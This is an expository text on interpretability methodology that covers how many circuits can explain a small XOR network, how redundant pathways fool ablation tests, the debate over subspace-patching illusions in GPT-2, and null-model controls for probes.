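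A processor differs from a neural network in many ways, and Jonas and Kording are careful not to equate it with a brain. But the same limit applies to networks, where switching off a unit can show that the output depends on it but not what the unit detects. Bau and colleagues, for example, could call a unit in their scene classifier a snow detector because they had compared its activations with photographs, not because they had switched it off.

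Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Language model researchers can approximate this condition by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, as Wang and colleagues did with names in GPT-2 small.

### Counting the circuits in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of one network can pass the tests researchers use. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

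They searched for explanations in two directions. One search started with the network:

1. List every circuit, meaning every choice of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.
2. Remove everything outside the circuit and check whether it still computes XOR without error.
3. For each circuit that passes, find every way of labelling its units as logic gates that agrees with their activations.

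This search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for units that might carry it out. To test a match, a program replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value on another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

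In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. By this definition, neither search gave an identifiable explanation of the XOR network.

Circuits that differ by a single connection count as different, so the 85 circuits are not necessarily 85 different mechanisms. The labels in step 3 only had to agree with recorded activations, which is a weaker requirement than passing a causal test. The 159 placements are stronger evidence because they passed a causal test and included two different algorithms.

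Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, which suggests that the many explanations were partly due to spare capacity.

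Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

One response is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers state their purpose.

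The comparison with mechanics holds only while the explanations give the same answer to every question the user will ask. Two circuits may both reproduce XOR but imply different effects from switching off a particular unit. A safety team that plans to disable a behaviour needs to know which is right. It cannot rely on choosing the simplest circuit, because several may be equally small, and Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra unit.

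### Two pathways when one is enough

Redundancy is a common reason for such ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a system with one binary input, X. The units A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. The rearranged example network, with k = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) and y = 1 − k, behaves the same way if its two inputs are always equal.

Removing unit A or unit B alone leaves the output Y unchanged, so someone who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither contributes. GPT-2's backup heads cause a similar error.

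Testing whole circuits is misleading in a different way. A circuit gives the right output for either value of X whether it contains only A, only B or both units. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule that treats the two units alike can break.

A different intervention does separate the three circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, Y becomes 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts that Y will stay at 0 because A is not part of it. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

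*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this with a measure of an explanation's error:

L(e) = E[D(answer from the network, answer from e)]

Here e is the explanation, D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E is the average over a chosen set of questions, such as "What is Y if A is set to 1?" An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce their number. In a large network, it is hard to know which questions to add, because redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts.

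Removing every combination of units would eventually find the redundant ones, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a cheaper method that searches for a circuit twice. The first search copies corrupted activations into the clean run, and the second copies clean activations into the corrupted run. They then sort the connections into three groups, two of which correspond to the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda described:

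- AND: connections found only by the first search, because all of them are needed.
- OR: connections found only by the second search, because any one of them is enough.
- ADDER: connections found by both searches. Each makes its own contribution.

The usual search deletes connections one by one and can miss OR connections, where either of two parallel pathways is enough to produce the output. It may delete the first pathway because the second still works, then keep the second because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order of deletion. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that rank all connections by a gradient estimate can miss both pathways, because neither has a noticeable effect while the other is working.

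Chen and colleagues checked their OR, AND and ADDER groups in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the model's predictions very little. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second ADDER connection added considerably to the damage. These results fit the intended meaning of the groups. However, the sorting can go wrong if one search returns a much larger circuit than the other, because its extra connections then look as though only that search could find them. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the two circuits about the same size.

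### Patching along a direction

Patching can also make a pathway seem to matter when the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole unit. A direction v is a list of weights, one per unit, with length 1. Patching along v from a source input into a target input changes the target's activations to

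a_target + (v · a_source − v · a_target) × v

This gives the target the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Their example is a network with three hidden units, here called u1, u2 and u3, that copies its input x to its output:

(u1, u2, u3) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × u1 + 2 × u2 + 1 × u3 = x

The signal passes through u3. The unit u1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while u2 is connected to the output but dormant (always 0). Patching either one alone therefore does not change the output.

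The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 weights u1 and u2 equally. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, although u3 is unchanged. The patch uses the variation in u1 to activate u2, which no input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. The direction was meant to encode the order of the two names, so patching it from a prompt with the names reversed should make the model favour the wrong one. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than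 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations cannot affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lay along those directions, most of its effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP did not weaken the model's preference for the right answer at all. They also ran the three patches in the residual stream. Every direction there can affect some later layer, so they instead removed the part of the trained direction that the name movers' queries ignore. All three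 patches had similar effects.

They found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL and showed that an edit made with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, is approximately equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all its effect. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not normally supply the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact did not predict where an edit would succeed.

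In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, mainly object that the test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, only the part of a direction that points along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), can affect y. For u3 alone, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this vector gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full effect, so the test would also count the pathway that carries the signal as an illusion.

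That result depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is only about 0.45. If we first rescale the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, the patch gives 5 again. But the direction they call illusory also gives 5 after the same treatment, because its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) too. With a single output, the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would swap the two directions' roles.

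Wu and colleagues make two further objections to the experiments on real models:

- In GPT-2 small, patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits because several components usually share a signal, and a few shifts of this size together would change the answer.
- In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction may therefore work for no other fact. This objection does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new names and sentences for testing.

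Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information, not as an illusion. The effect may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. The stronger claim, that the model itself uses a direction to carry the order of the names, needs evidence from the model's normal operation, and the −8% for the whole MLP is evidence against it. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because two parts of the MLP could both carry the order and cancel each other, as h1 and h3 do in the example network when x1 changes at (1, 1). Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, since it would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating components.

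They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, with a stronger effect than before. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show what the layer has learned.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis failed to allow for chance when testing so many places. At the usual 5% threshold, about 500 of 10,000 places will pass even when there is nothing to find.

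The paper collects similar findings from networks with random weights, including Adebayo and colleagues' saliency maps, the features that sparse autoencoders find, and probes that recover grammatical information. Causal searches for circuits and for matching algorithms can also succeed in these networks. An interchange test is weaker evidence than it seems if the researcher may choose a very flexible mapping between the algorithm's values and the network's activations.

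The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on systems that lack the supposed mechanism, called null models, and to compare the scores. If B is the number of null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that the null models rarely do as well as the real network. The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model, with 100 randomly reinitialised copies as the null models. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

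Despite these results, the other layers may still contain the information. Words such as "terrible" indicate a review's sentiment before the network has done anything, and random layers preserve much of their input. A probe may therefore succeed because of the text rather than anything the model has computed. BERT could still be computing something about sentiment despite the failure to pass, because the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

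What the test can show depends on the null model. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the null models kept the trained vectors for each token and had random weights only in the later layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did significantly better. The trained layers therefore add something to what the token vectors already contain, which a comparison with guessing could not have shown. Other null models include partly trained networks and networks with only one block randomised.

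The test takes little compute, since 20 null models are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Someone who examines many layers needs more, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, as in the dead salmon study. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which takes at least 239 null models to reach.

Comparison with null models also can't distinguish between explanations that all beat them. Several incompatible circuits for XOR could easily pass this test. The paper therefore calls it a low bar. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well, and how much the result varies between samples of data.

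Experiments that switch units off can use a similar control, by switching off the same number of randomly chosen units. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this control with a probe that detects, from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, whether a statement is true. They switched off sets of sparse-autoencoder features and counted how often the model changed its answer between "True" and "False".

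| Features switched off | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Important to the probe and to the model's output, by gradient | 13% to 27% |
| Important only to the probe | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The first group's lead is partly expected, because the gradient already indicated that those features affect the answer. The other two rows are more informative. Features that mattered only to the probe changed more answers than random features did, but they had little influence on the model considering how heavily a truth detector relied on them.
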